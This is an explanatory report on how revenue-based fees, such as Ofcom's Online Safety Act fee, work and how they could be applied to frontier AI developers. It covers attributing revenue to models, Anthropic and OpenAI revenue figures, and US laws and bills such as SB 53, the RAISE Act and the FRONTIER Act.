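# Revenue-based fees on AI firms and the attribution of revenue to frontier models

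## What a revenue-based fee is and where frontier AI revenue comes from

A revenue-based fee is a charge a regulated company pays in proportion to its revenue, usually to fund the regulator that oversees it. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charge large online services such a fee. The same kind of fee could fund oversight of companies that develop frontier AI models, loosely the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

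A revenue-based fee can be calculated for AI much as it is elsewhere. Attributing revenue to a particular product, model or company is harder, because much AI revenue comes through cloud contracts, subscriptions, advertising and other companies' products.

### Fee, tax and fine

Governments charge companies a percentage of revenue for quite different purposes, and the purpose determines how large the percentage can be.

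A regulatory fee recovers the cost of regulation. In Britain, the total fees must equal Ofcom's annual cost of online safety work, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* (2024). The government caps Ofcom's total budget. It also paid for the early work, which companies are to repay through additional fees over several years. The aim is for the regime to have no net effect on public finances.

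A tax has no such limit. Britain's Digital Services Tax, introduced in 2020, took 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earned from UK users. The money went to general spending, and the amount raised rose as the companies grew.

A fine punishes a breach, and a company's revenue only sets the maximum, so that the penalty can hurt a large company as much as a small one. Under the Online Safety Act, the maximum is the greater of £18 million and 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, which is roughly what it earns worldwide from the regulated parts of its services. A company that obeys the law pays no fine but still owes the annual fee.

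### The basic formula

In its simplest form the fee is a share of a bill:

fee = cost to be recovered × (the payer's revenue ÷ the revenue of all payers)

The regulator divides the cost by the combined revenue of all payers to get the tariff, the percentage of its revenue that each payer owes for the year. If the regulator needs £50 million and the paying companies have £200 billion of revenue between them, the tariff is 0.025%, and a company with £1 billion of revenue owes £250,000. At the rates above, the Digital Services Tax on £1 billion of UK revenue would come to just under £20 million, and the largest possible fine would be £100 million.

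A legislature sets a tax rate before knowing how much the tax will raise, whereas the tariff for a cost-recovery fee is calculated from the cost it has to cover. If every payer's revenue doubles while the regulator's budget stays the same, the tariff halves and nobody's fee changes.

The payers are also dividing a fixed sum, so each has an interest in how the others count their revenue. If one company leaves £10 billion out of its return, the total drops to £190 billion, the tariff rises to about 0.0263%, and the company with £1 billion of revenue pays about £13,000 more. The regulator still collects its £50 million, whereas under a tax the treasury would bear the loss.

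### Why charge on revenue

A regulator that bases fees on revenue does not have to invent a measure, because companies already count their revenue and auditors already check the total in the annual accounts. Revenue also partly reflects a company's ability to pay, which a flat fee does not. DSIT made proportionality one of its three principles for Ofcom's fees, along with transparency and stability. It wanted the threshold (the revenue level at which a company starts to pay) to be high enough to limit the effect on small and medium-sized businesses.

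Profit would be a poor base for a fee on AI firms at present, even if it may seem a fairer guide to ability to pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. A fee on operating profit would have collected nothing from either company that quarter.

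The main doubt about basing fees on revenue is that revenue may not track a model's risk or the cost of testing it. Nolan reported that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly offsetting the gain from heavier use. A price cut shrinks the fee base, the quantity on which the fee is calculated, without making the model safer or quicker to test. The problem is worse when a capable model earns little.

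The Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to use other factors in addition to revenue when setting fees. DSIT suggested some, such as the number of services a company runs and its market presence. An AI regulator with similar freedom could take into account the number of models it has to examine. Each added factor would make the fee more complicated and harder for companies to predict.

### Six routes from model to money

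Firms earn money from frontier models in at least six ways. The descriptions below begin with customers who pay only for the model and end with users who pay nothing.

The simplest source of revenue is direct sale by the token. A business connects its own software to the model and pays for each token, a small unit of text that the model processes. Customers who paid by usage supplied about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), which relays press reports of the company's draft prospectus. Anthropic expects usage-based payments to supply the great majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future. Many of these customers are large. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, counted more than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users that each brought in at least $100,000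 over twelve months. Because developers price their models separately, a usage-based bill normally shows which model the customer used.

The next source is subscriptions to the developer's own apps. A subscriber pays a fixed price per period and may use several models, so the payment can be traced to the developer but not to a specific model. Subscriptions brought Anthropic $789 million in 2025, about 17% of its revenue. They matter more to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which according to 凤凰网科技 has over 100 million paying users and gets about half its revenue from consumers.

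AI firms also sell through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and offer Anthropic's models to their customers. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus: sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. The cloud companies received about 16 cents of each dollar sold this way, some $351 million over the year. They also bill the customers, and at the end of 2025 Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

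These figures overlap because usage and subscriptions are categories of how customers pay, while the 47% refers to where they buy. If a bank pays by the token to use Claude through Amazon's cloud, its spending is counted in both the $3.8 billion and the $2.16 billion. If all cloud sales were billed by the token, which is plausible but not confirmed by the published figures, Anthropic's direct sales by the token were only about $1.6 billion.

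A fourth route is through partners, which buy or license access to a model, build it into their own products and charge their own customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) describes how GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two tools that help programmers write code, both offer Claude alongside models from OpenAI and Google. A programmer's monthly payment for one of these tools may therefore go to several model developers. Two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed it. Other partners take a broader licence. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Google's Gemini, so features that carry Apple's name will rely on Gemini.

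Office software and broad cloud contracts bundle the model with other products for one price. Google has included Gemini in its business plans for Workspace, its package of email, documents and video calls, since January 2025. A company on such a plan pays for each employee, whether or not that employee uses Gemini, and its invoice does not list a separate amount for Gemini.

Advertising is the last route and the most distant from the model. Google shows advertisements beside and within the summaries that its Gemini models write at the top of search results. Advertisers pay for the attention of people who read the summaries for free. How much of this revenue is attributable to the model depends on what the same page would have earned without it, and invoices don't record that amount. Not every developer has this problem. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes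 that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement.

Some large sums connected with AI fall outside all six routes. In one quarter of the first half of 2026, according to Rijo, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than it earned from advertising. That income reflects the value of a shareholding, not payments from customers for using a model. Cloud companies also rent computing power to the developers. A fee could be defined to include or exclude that rent, but a regulator that counted both the rent and the developer's sales would charge some of the same money twice, because the developer pays part of its rent from its sales.

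### How large the sums are

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales. Rijo gives $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the 0.025% tariff in the example above, Anthropic would have owed about $10,000 for 2023 and $8.3 million for the first nine months of 2026.

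OpenAI has published no such filing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes to an unnamed person familiar with the matter the figure of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, the first time the company's quarterly revenue reached that level. The year-earlier figure in the table below is calculated from 凤凰网科技's statement that revenue had grown to about 2.6 times its former level.

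| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some channels. They still show how quickly each company's share of the fees would change. If these two had been the only payers, Anthropic would have owed about 27% of the regulator's cost based on third-quarter 2025 figures and about 63% a year later. OpenAI's fee would have fallen by half even though its revenue more than doubled.

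A revenue-based fee also needs a figure for revenue that the company has booked. Annualised revenue instead projects a recent pace of sales over a full year, which investors find useful in a company growing as quickly as OpenAI. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of September 2026, as 凤凰网科技 reports, although the company had brought in $10 billion in the quarter just finished.

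Total revenue is a fair first estimate of AI revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little else, but not for Google, Microsoft or Meta. Their totals include revenue from search advertising, office software, cloud hosting and social media, most of which they offered long before they had frontier models. Even an audited total does not show how much came from Gemini or Copilot.

### Which company, which revenue, which model

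People who debate charging AI firms often conflate three questions that need separate answers. A single sale shows how the questions differ. Suppose a British bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon bills the bank and keeps about $16 as its fee, while Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue.

A legislature can decide which company is legally liable for the fee without tracing any revenue to a model. It could charge the developer, the reseller or both, and could exempt any company below a threshold. A law might use total revenue to decide which companies are large enough to pay, then charge the fee on a narrower base.

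The law has to define the fee base, which is the revenue that counts towards the fee. This includes whether the sale enters at $100 or at the $84 left after Amazon's share, and whether sales abroad count. The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to 金融界, so a British regulator that counted only domestic sales would have a far smaller base than one that counted worldwide revenue, as Ofcom does. A regulator with a fixed cost to recover would raise the same amount from a smaller base by charging a higher tariff, but the bill would be divided differently if some payers made a larger share of their sales in Britain than others.

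Only some fee designs require attributing revenue to particular models. The bank may have sent its hard problems to Anthropic's most capable model and its routine ones to a smaller, cheaper model. Several US laws and bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and one company can sell models above and below that threshold. If the fee applies only to revenue from frontier models, someone must divide the bank's $100 between the models before the regulator can calculate the fee. A fee on the developer's whole turnover doesn't require this division.

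## How Ofcom turns worldwide revenue into an annual fee

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom regulates services where people in the UK can search the web, view pornography or see what other users post. The largest companies providing these services pay Ofcom a fee, which is the same percentage of each company's worldwide revenue from them. The fee can already apply to part of AI developers' revenue, although Parliament did not design it for them.

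### From the Act to the invoice

Parliament, ministers and Ofcom each decide part of the fee. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) explains that the Act makes industry pay for online safety regulation and ties the fee to a provider's qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR), but leaves Ofcom to define QWR in regulations. The Secretary of State sets the revenue threshold on Ofcom's advice and must approve any exemption. Ofcom must publish a statement of charging principles before it can charge fees, and it calculates the tariff each year.

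Ofcom defined QWR as the revenue a company receives worldwide in connection with the "relevant parts" of its regulated services. The law firm Wiggin (2025) lists three kinds of relevant part: those where people may encounter user-generated content, search content, or pornography that the provider publishes. A company with several regulated services adds their revenue together. Lord Leong, the minister who took the regulations through the Lords, gave the example of Apple, which would have to separate its revenue because it sells devices as well as running online services. If a sum comes only partly from a relevant part, the company chooses a "just and reasonable" method to split it. In the same debate, Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer and accountant, wondered why Ofcom had not used "true and fair", the standard that accountants already know (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

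A company becomes liable for the fee when its QWR reaches £250 million in the qualifying period, which is the calendar year two years before the charging year. It is exempt if its UK referable revenue, the portion that comes from UK users of the relevant parts, is below £10 million. Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State, accepted both figures in November 2025. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) wrote that the threshold would spare small services and that the exemption would let companies build up a UK business before paying. She also promised to review the threshold after the first charging year.

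Suppose a company makes cameras and runs a video-sharing site. It earned £1.5 billion in the qualifying year, including £600 million from advertising beside users' videos. UK users accounted for £40 million of that advertising revenue. Only the £600 million counts as QWR. The company is above the threshold and earns too much in the UK to be exempt, so it owes the 0.025% tariff on the full £600 million, which is £150,000. If UK users had accounted for £9 million instead of £40 million, it would have owed nothing.

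A company must notify Ofcom on its own initiative. Its first notification must list all its regulated services, state its QWR with supporting evidence, and include a senior manager's declaration that the evidence is accurate and complete. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), Ofcom then asks the company for updated figures each year. If the company drops below the threshold, it must tell Ofcom at least six months before the charging year starts, and it must notify again if its revenue recovers.

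Once the notification window closes, Ofcom checks the returns and works out the tariff from its costs and the payers' combined QWR. Companies can only estimate their fee until the tariff is set. They have 30 days from the invoice date to pay, and those with larger bills can choose to pay in instalments.

Stevenson also asked what would happen if companies refused to pay, given that most of those expected to pay are based outside the UK. In a letter after the debate, Leong (2025) explained that Ofcom can issue a penalty notice to a company that does not pay in full, and can go to court for the money. Ofcom carries any gap between fees and costs into the next year. Part 6 of the Act, *Duties of providers of regulated services*, requires Ofcom to publish a statement after each charging year showing the fees it received, the unpaid fees it still expects to recover and what its online safety work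 cost. If the work cost £92 million and Ofcom received £89 million in fees and expected to recover no more, it would add £3 million to the next year's bill. It would subtract any surplus.

So the companies that pay eventually cover any fees that others never pay, though a single default has little effect unless it is by one of the largest companies.

### The first charging year

The threshold regulations took effect on 11 December 2025, according to Ofcom's *Statement of Charging Principles* (2026), and companies had four months to notify Ofcom. Ofcom planned to send invoices in September 2026 but sent them in October. The second year follows a more regular calendar, in which Ofcom publishes the tariff before the charging year begins.

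| | 2026/27 | 2027/28 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted | 2024 | 2025 |
| Notifications due | 11 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Tariff published | by 23 October 2026 | March 2027 (expected) |
| Invoices sent | October 2026 | from April 2027 (expected) |

Over 40 companies notified Ofcom. In its 2024 consultation Ofcom had expected 20 to 40 payers, while Leong told the Lords in September 2025 that about 60 companies would probably be liable. Leong's estimate may have been too high, or some liable companies may not have come forward. If the missing companies were all close to the threshold, their absence would hardly affect the others' fees, because twenty companies with £250 million each would add £5 billion to a total that Ofcom had estimated at £350 billion to £400 billion. The absence of one company with £50 billion would affect those fees considerably.

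Ofcom found some of the notifications hard to follow and used its legal powers to demand more information from some companies. Some had not fully described their regulated services, and others had not shown how they calculated their QWR.

Ofcom's online safety costs rose every year while it was building the regime. Meta's response to the 2024 consultation listed them as £44 million in 2022/23, £54 million in 2023/24 and £71 million in 2024/25. Leong gave a figure of close to £92 million for 2025/26, including a share of Ofcom's general running costs. The rise explains why the forecast tariff went up from the consultation's figure of about 0.02%, which assumed costs of about £70 million. Recovering £92 million from the same estimated revenue would require a tariff between 0.023% and 0.026%, which fits the range of 0.02% to 0.03% that Leong gave Parliament. Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial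 online safety fees notification window* reported that in April 2026 Ofcom was still giving companies that range for planning.

Ofcom has since published the actual 2026/27 tariff in its updated Tariff Tables, but the calculations here use 0.025%, the middle of the forecast range. At that rate, a company just over the threshold would pay about £62,500, and one with £100 billion of QWR would pay £25 million.

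### Worldwide or UK revenue

Meta, Google, Microsoft and X all criticised the proposed fees in responses that Ofcom published (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta, Google and others push back on proposed UK online safety fees*). Google wanted Ofcom to count only revenue from UK users.

Google saw no reason for revenue from users in other countries to affect what a company pays, because the Act is meant to make online services safer for people in the UK and Ofcom spends the fees on that work. In Google's example, a provider with £800 million of worldwide revenue, only £11 million of it from the UK, would have to pay, while a provider with £240 million, all from the UK, would not.

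At 0.025%, the first company would owe £200,000, or nearly 2% of its UK revenue. That is a heavy charge on a company with so little UK business, and it supports Google's complaint that the fee can be out of proportion to a company's presence in the country. The comparison with the second company is weaker, because its £240 million is below the £250 million threshold whichever revenue Ofcom counts. If Ofcom switched to UK revenue and kept the same threshold, both companies would be exempt. Google's example therefore shows a problem with the threshold as much as with the use of worldwide revenue.

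Google also argued that companies would pay twice for the same users. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large platforms and search engines a supervisory fee based on their average monthly users in the EU, and Ofcom's fee would then be based partly on revenue from those same users. But the two fees fund different regulators, and including EU revenue does not let Ofcom collect more than its own costs. It does mean that a company with a large European business pays a bigger share of those costs, which was Google's first argument.

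A stronger objection is that the fee could discourage companies from entering the UK. Ofcom acknowledged this risk in its consultation and relied on the £10 million exemption to limit it. Kendall agreed. The exemption protects new entrants, but it ends abruptly. A company with £2 billion of QWR pays nothing while its UK revenue is £9.9 million, but owes £500,000, or 5% of its UK revenue, once that revenue reaches £10 million. Ofcom could soften this by phasing in the fee as UK revenue rises from, say, £10 million to £50 million.

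Ofcom defended using worldwide revenue partly because some providers do not keep separate accounts for the UK and the rest of the world. Google replied that the exemption already requires companies to work out their UK revenue, so Ofcom must think it possible. This is a fair point, but calculating a fee from UK revenue would be harder than checking the exemption. A company with hundreds of millions of pounds of UK revenue needs only a rough estimate to show that it is above £10 million. If the fee itself depended on UK revenue, every pound would affect the bill, and companies would have to decide where each user was and which country each advertising payment belonged to.

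Ministers gave broader reasons for using worldwide revenue. Leong told the Lords that it reflected the global nature of online services and was fair across providers, and that the Act applies to foreign companies with links to the UK. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who had worked on the Act in government, asked whether anyone had formally assessed the effect on companies with limited UK operations. Leong's reply covered the £10 million exemption but mentioned no assessment. His reasons explain why Ofcom regulates foreign companies, but not why a company's sales in Brazil should affect its share of the cost.

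A stronger reason is that the Act requires Ofcom to use the same definition of QWR for the fee and for the largest possible fine, except where several companies in a group are jointly liable. Had Ofcom counted only UK revenue, the maximum fine would have fallen along with the fee. Google's company with £800 million worldwide now faces a maximum of £80 million. If only UK revenue counted, its QWR would be £11 million and the maximum would fall to the Act's fixed alternative of £18 million. A fine that large companies could easily pay would weaken the regime, so Ofcom had good reason to choose worldwide revenue under the law as it stood. A legislature writing a new law for AI could avoid the problem by defining revenue separately for fees and fines.

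The five largest providers would together pay about the same whether fees were based on worldwide or UK-only revenue, because they account for about 90% of total QWR under either definition, according to an Ofcom estimate that Google itself noted. Individual companies' fees could change a lot, however, because using worldwide revenue favours companies that earn a larger share of their revenue in the UK than the average. If payers together earned 8% of their QWR in the UK, a company that earned 40% of its QWR there would pay five times as much under a UK-only fee, and a company that earned 2% there would pay a quarter as much.

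Google is right that worldwide revenue is a poor measure of the regulatory work a company causes in the UK. UK revenue would be somewhat closer, but it would also understate the work caused by a popular service that earns little, or a small one that causes serious harm. Google's suggestion of lower fees for services that reduce their risk to "low" addresses this problem more directly. But fees would then depend on Ofcom's risk judgements, so companies would probably contest those judgements.

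### Who should pay, and how large a share

Meta objected mainly to how few companies would pay. It pointed out that Ofcom expected 20 to 40 companies to fund the regulation of more than 100,000 services, whatever their risk or number of UK users. Meta proposed a threshold between £65 million and £100 million. Ofcom's analysis associated small and medium-sized businesses with revenue of up to £50 million, so a £65 million threshold would exclude nearly all of them. At a tariff of 0.02%, a company at that threshold would pay £13,000.

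Ofcom had argued in the consultation that a threshold as low as £50 million would bring in many relatively small companies, add to its own administrative costs and barely reduce what the largest companies pay. Meta accepted the last point but argued that an annual fee reminds companies that they are regulated and gives Ofcom regular contact with them. That may be true, but Ofcom could get the same benefit from a simple duty to register, without charging anyone £13,000.

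Meta also noted that "workability", which Ofcom had weighed heavily, was not one of the principles in the government's guidance on fees. This did not trouble ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025) records a minister quoting Ofcom's view that £250 million "strikes the right balance between proportionality and workability".

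Meta also proposed charging any provider with a service that has at least 3 million monthly users in the UK, about 5% of the population, even if its QWR is below the threshold. The £10 million exemption would still apply. Ofcom had estimated QWR for 27 companies that it thought might have many UK users, and six were below £200 million, so such companies do exist. But Meta would still have calculated fees from worldwide revenue, so no company's fee would reflect the size of its UK audience, which was the mismatch Meta had complained about.

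Google disliked the rule that adds up the revenue of all a company's regulated services. A provider with one service earning £251 million and another earning £20 million pays a fee on £271 million, although the smaller service would owe nothing if a separate company owned it. At 0.02%, the smaller service adds £4,000 to the bill. Google's alternative would create a much larger gap, because a company with five services earning £200 million each would pay nothing on £1 billion of revenue. Ofcom's rule is better because it treats companies with the same total revenue alike, however they divide their products.

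Both companies wanted a cap. Meta proposed that no company should pay more than 20% of Ofcom's online safety costs. In its example, total QWR is £475 billion and one company has £115 billion of it, or 24.2%. Ofcom would disregard £25 billion of that company's revenue, leaving it with £90 billion out of £450 billion, or 20%.

Applied to costs of £92 million, the cap would work like this:

| | No cap | 20% cap |
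|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 0.0194% | 0.0204% |
| Largest company pays | £22.3 million | £18.4 million |
| All others pay | £69.7 million | £73.6 million |

The cap saves the largest company £3.9 million, which the others pay instead. Meta argued that a cap would make fees more stable because one company's sudden growth would no longer disrupt everyone else's bills, but without a cap that growth lowers those bills. The cap would mostly protect the biggest companies from paying more as they grow. If five companies hold 90% of QWR, they average 18% each, so one or more of them could easily be above 20%. Meta's better argument was that people might suspect Ofcom of favouring a company that paid for a large part of its budget, though a company that has to pay has little leverage.

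Google preferred a cap based on profit, as in the EU, where a provider's supervisory fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its annual worldwide net income. Under such a cap, a loss-making developer would pay nothing. In the EU, companies below their own limits cover the amount that capped companies don't pay.

Ofcom kept the single percentage. It had said in the consultation that it could find no objective basis for charging companies with higher QWR a different rate from those with lower QWR. Google agreed that one rate for everyone was fair, subject to its other objections. MLex's *UK finalizes online safety fees regime, confirms public list of paying platforms* (2026) reported that the final charging principles largely confirmed the original model. Kendall left open one way to reflect risk by asking Ofcom to prioritise reviewing exemptions for lower-risk sectors such as vertical search services,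 which search within a single subject such as flights or insurance.

### How far the fee reaches AI

The fee depends on what users can do with a service, whatever technology runs it. The Act treats a service as a search engine if it lets people search more than one website or database, so a chatbot that looks up answers across the web can count as one. A chatbot app can also be a user-to-user service, for example if people can publish characters they have created for others to talk to. An AI tool that produces pornography may fall under the rules for pornographic services. A chatbot that only replies to the person typing, with none of these features, has no relevant part, so its revenue does not count towards QWR.

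Ofcom had said that both search and user-to-user services could include AI chatbots. In the Lords, Camrose asked whether the law would treat such a chatbot as a service of its own or as a mixture of the two, and whether a chatbot that loses money could have negative QWR. Leong did not answer either question, but the rules largely settle both. A company adds up the revenue from all relevant parts of its services, so how each part is labelled makes little difference to the fee. Revenue is what customers and advertisers pay, before any costs are deducted, so a loss does not make it negative.

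The harder question is which of a developer's sales arise "in connection with" a relevant part. Ofcom's guidance offers a test: if a company would not have earned some or all of a type of revenue without the relevant part, some or all of that revenue should count. The test can even bring in part of the revenue of an unregulated service. Applied to the main ways of selling AI, it gives roughly these results:

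| Revenue | Does it count towards QWR? |
|---|---|
| Advertising beside AI summaries in a search engine | Yes, as search revenue |
| Subscriptions to a chatbot that can search the web | Probably in part |
| Subscriptions to a chatbot with no relevant part | No |
| Tokens sold to a business for its own software | Usually not |
| The same model sold through a cloud company | Usually not |

Under the Act, Google's search advertising revenue counts in full towards QWR, because Gemini summaries and the ordinary links below them are both search content. Google therefore does not have to work out how much of an advertiser's payment is due to each. But when Google sells Gemini to a bank for sorting its internal documents, the bank's payment normally falls outside QWR, even though the same model can be in both products.

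Subscription revenue is harder to attribute because one payment may cover web search, writing, coding and image generation. A developer could argue that most subscribers would stay if it removed web search, and therefore count only a small part of the price. Ofcom could reply that many would leave if the chatbot had no access to current information, and an invoice would not settle the disagreement. Revenue from businesses can also be hard to attribute if the developer provides a web-search tool with the model, because the business customer may run the search service that people use.

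OpenAI's presence on Ofcom's register of categorised services is the clearest sign that the Act reaches specialist AI companies. Ofcom placed 39 services on the register in July 2026, giving them extra duties under the Act. MLex's *Meta, Google, OpenAI face UK categorization with extra online safety requirements* lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies affected. Only regulated services can go on the register, so OpenAI runs at least one. This does not establish that OpenAI owes the fee, because the fee depends on a provider's revenue, not on the users and features that determine a service's categorisation.

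Ofcom has also published a list of the legal entities it invoiced for 2026/27. A company's presence on the list reveals little by itself about its AI activity, because a company such as Google or Microsoft could owe a fee on search revenue alone.

Anthropic, a specialist developer, had revenue of roughly £300 million in 2024, or a little over £200 million without its sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Even if all its other sales were in scope, it was below the £250 million threshold for liability in the first charging year unless a substantial part of the cloud sales also counted.

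The second year could be different. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about £2.8 billion. OpenAI passed the annual threshold in that quarter alone if 9% of this revenue came from relevant parts. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in about £600 million over 2025. It would be liable if relevant parts of its chatbot, Claude, accounted for more than about 42% of that sum and at least £10 million of the qualifying revenue came from the UK.

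Even then, most of Anthropic's revenue would not count towards the fee. At 0.025%, Anthropic would owe about £150,000 if all its subscription revenue counted and nothing else did, and about £870,000 if its whole 2025 revenue counted. The difference comes from roughly £2.9 billion of sales, mostly to businesses that paid for the models by usage. A regulator that wanted to charge for overseeing the models themselves would need to define revenue to include those sales.

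## Deciding which revenue counts under AI laws and bills

Several American laws and bills already use revenue to decide which AI developers they cover, and all of them count sales to businesses, which mostly fall outside Ofcom's fee. The state laws include California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Among the bills in Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of frontier models, and Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax AI companies.

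| Law or bill | Revenue counted | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | All revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year | Over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Over $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | All revenue of the developer and its affiliates over 36 months | Over $50 million, and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Bill, text of July 2026 |
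| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | The same | Over $5 billion, and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Bill, text of July 2026 |
| Sanders bill | Gross receipts from AI businesses in a calendar year | Over $200 million | Bill, 2026 |

Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's law matters most here because it also makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them, but it doesn't specify how to divide the cost among them.

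### Everything the group earns

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, those it controls, and those under the same control. Google therefore has to count the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, and of Alphabet's other businesses. The revenue does not have to come from AI or from customers in New York, although the law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

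The Act does not define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether a developer should count the full price of a sale through a cloud partner or only its own share. The choice makes little difference when revenue only determines whether a developer is above or below a threshold. Anthropic's revenue rose from below the threshold in 2024 to nine times the threshold in 2025, and it would have been well above the threshold that year even without sales through cloud partners.

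New York's law originally covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to a summary by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright that PYMNTS carried. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law into line with California's. Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, confirm that the two states now use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

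Revenue is easier to check than training costs, which few companies publish. But using revenue instead excludes a developer that has spent heavily on a frontier model and not yet sold much.

### Revenue combined with AI spending

The FRONTIER Act would use both measures, partly to deal with developers whose spending far exceeds their sales. A company has to meet both tests to count as a large or very large frontier developer. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large ones would also face assessments by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

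The revenue test again covers the whole group, so nobody has to work out how much revenue came from AI. The spending test does require attribution, because it counts only money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company's accounts treat it as an immediate expense or as an investment. The list doesn't include running a finished model for customers, so a company that trains models and serves customers from the same data centre would have to split its costs, much as other laws might require it to split its revenue.

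The 36-month period moves forward every month. On 1 January 2026 it covered the calendar years 2023 to 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $5.012 billion, just over the $5 billion needed for the upper tier. A month earlier, Anthropic would still have been below that threshold. New York checks revenue only once a year, so a developer that passes $500 million in February does not become a large developer until the following January.

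An under secretary at the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That makes sense if training costs keep rising. But if training becomes cheap enough that companies spending less than $1 billion in three years can build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover those companies.

The bill's definition of an affiliate is also flawed because it refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. New York's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, but it could matter to a corporate group near one of the thresholds.

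Developers would pay part of the cost of oversight without any fee formula, because each would hire and pay its own auditor. The amount would depend on the auditor's work and prices, not on the developer's revenue.

### AI receipts alone

Of the four texts, only the Sanders bill separates AI revenue from a company's other revenue. It counts gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services and advanced robotics. It defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other three.

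This definition of AI revenue is much broader than sales of frontier models. It could cover a company that makes chips for data centres but has never trained a model, or a cloud company that distributes another developer's model.

The bill uses these receipts only to decide who owes the tax. Each company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the government half of its shares. A company with 1 million shares would have to issue another 1 million. Once its AI receipts were over $200 million, a further $10 billion would not change the number of shares it owed.

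Sanders would also have the Federal Trade Commission split AI businesses from the rest of their corporate groups within 90 days. The separated company could not run any other kind of business or belong to a company that did. All its revenue would then be AI revenue, which would remove most of the attribution problem. Simpler accounting alone would not justify breaking up Google, but Sanders has larger aims.

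Even here, a company has to attribute some revenue first, because the duty to separate applies only to companies already over the threshold. Amazon and Google would be so far over it that a rough estimate would be enough. A manufacturer that sells the same chips to data centres and carmakers might have to trace its sales customer by customer.

The bill would require businesses that buy more than a set amount of AI services, hardware, data centres or robotics in a year to report how much they spent and with whom. The tax authority could then check a seller's figures against its customers'. Small purchases and consumer subscriptions would not appear in these reports, so the check would work better for a chipmaker than for a chatbot company.

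### New York's "pro rata shares"

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act through a new office. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September 2026. The office opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

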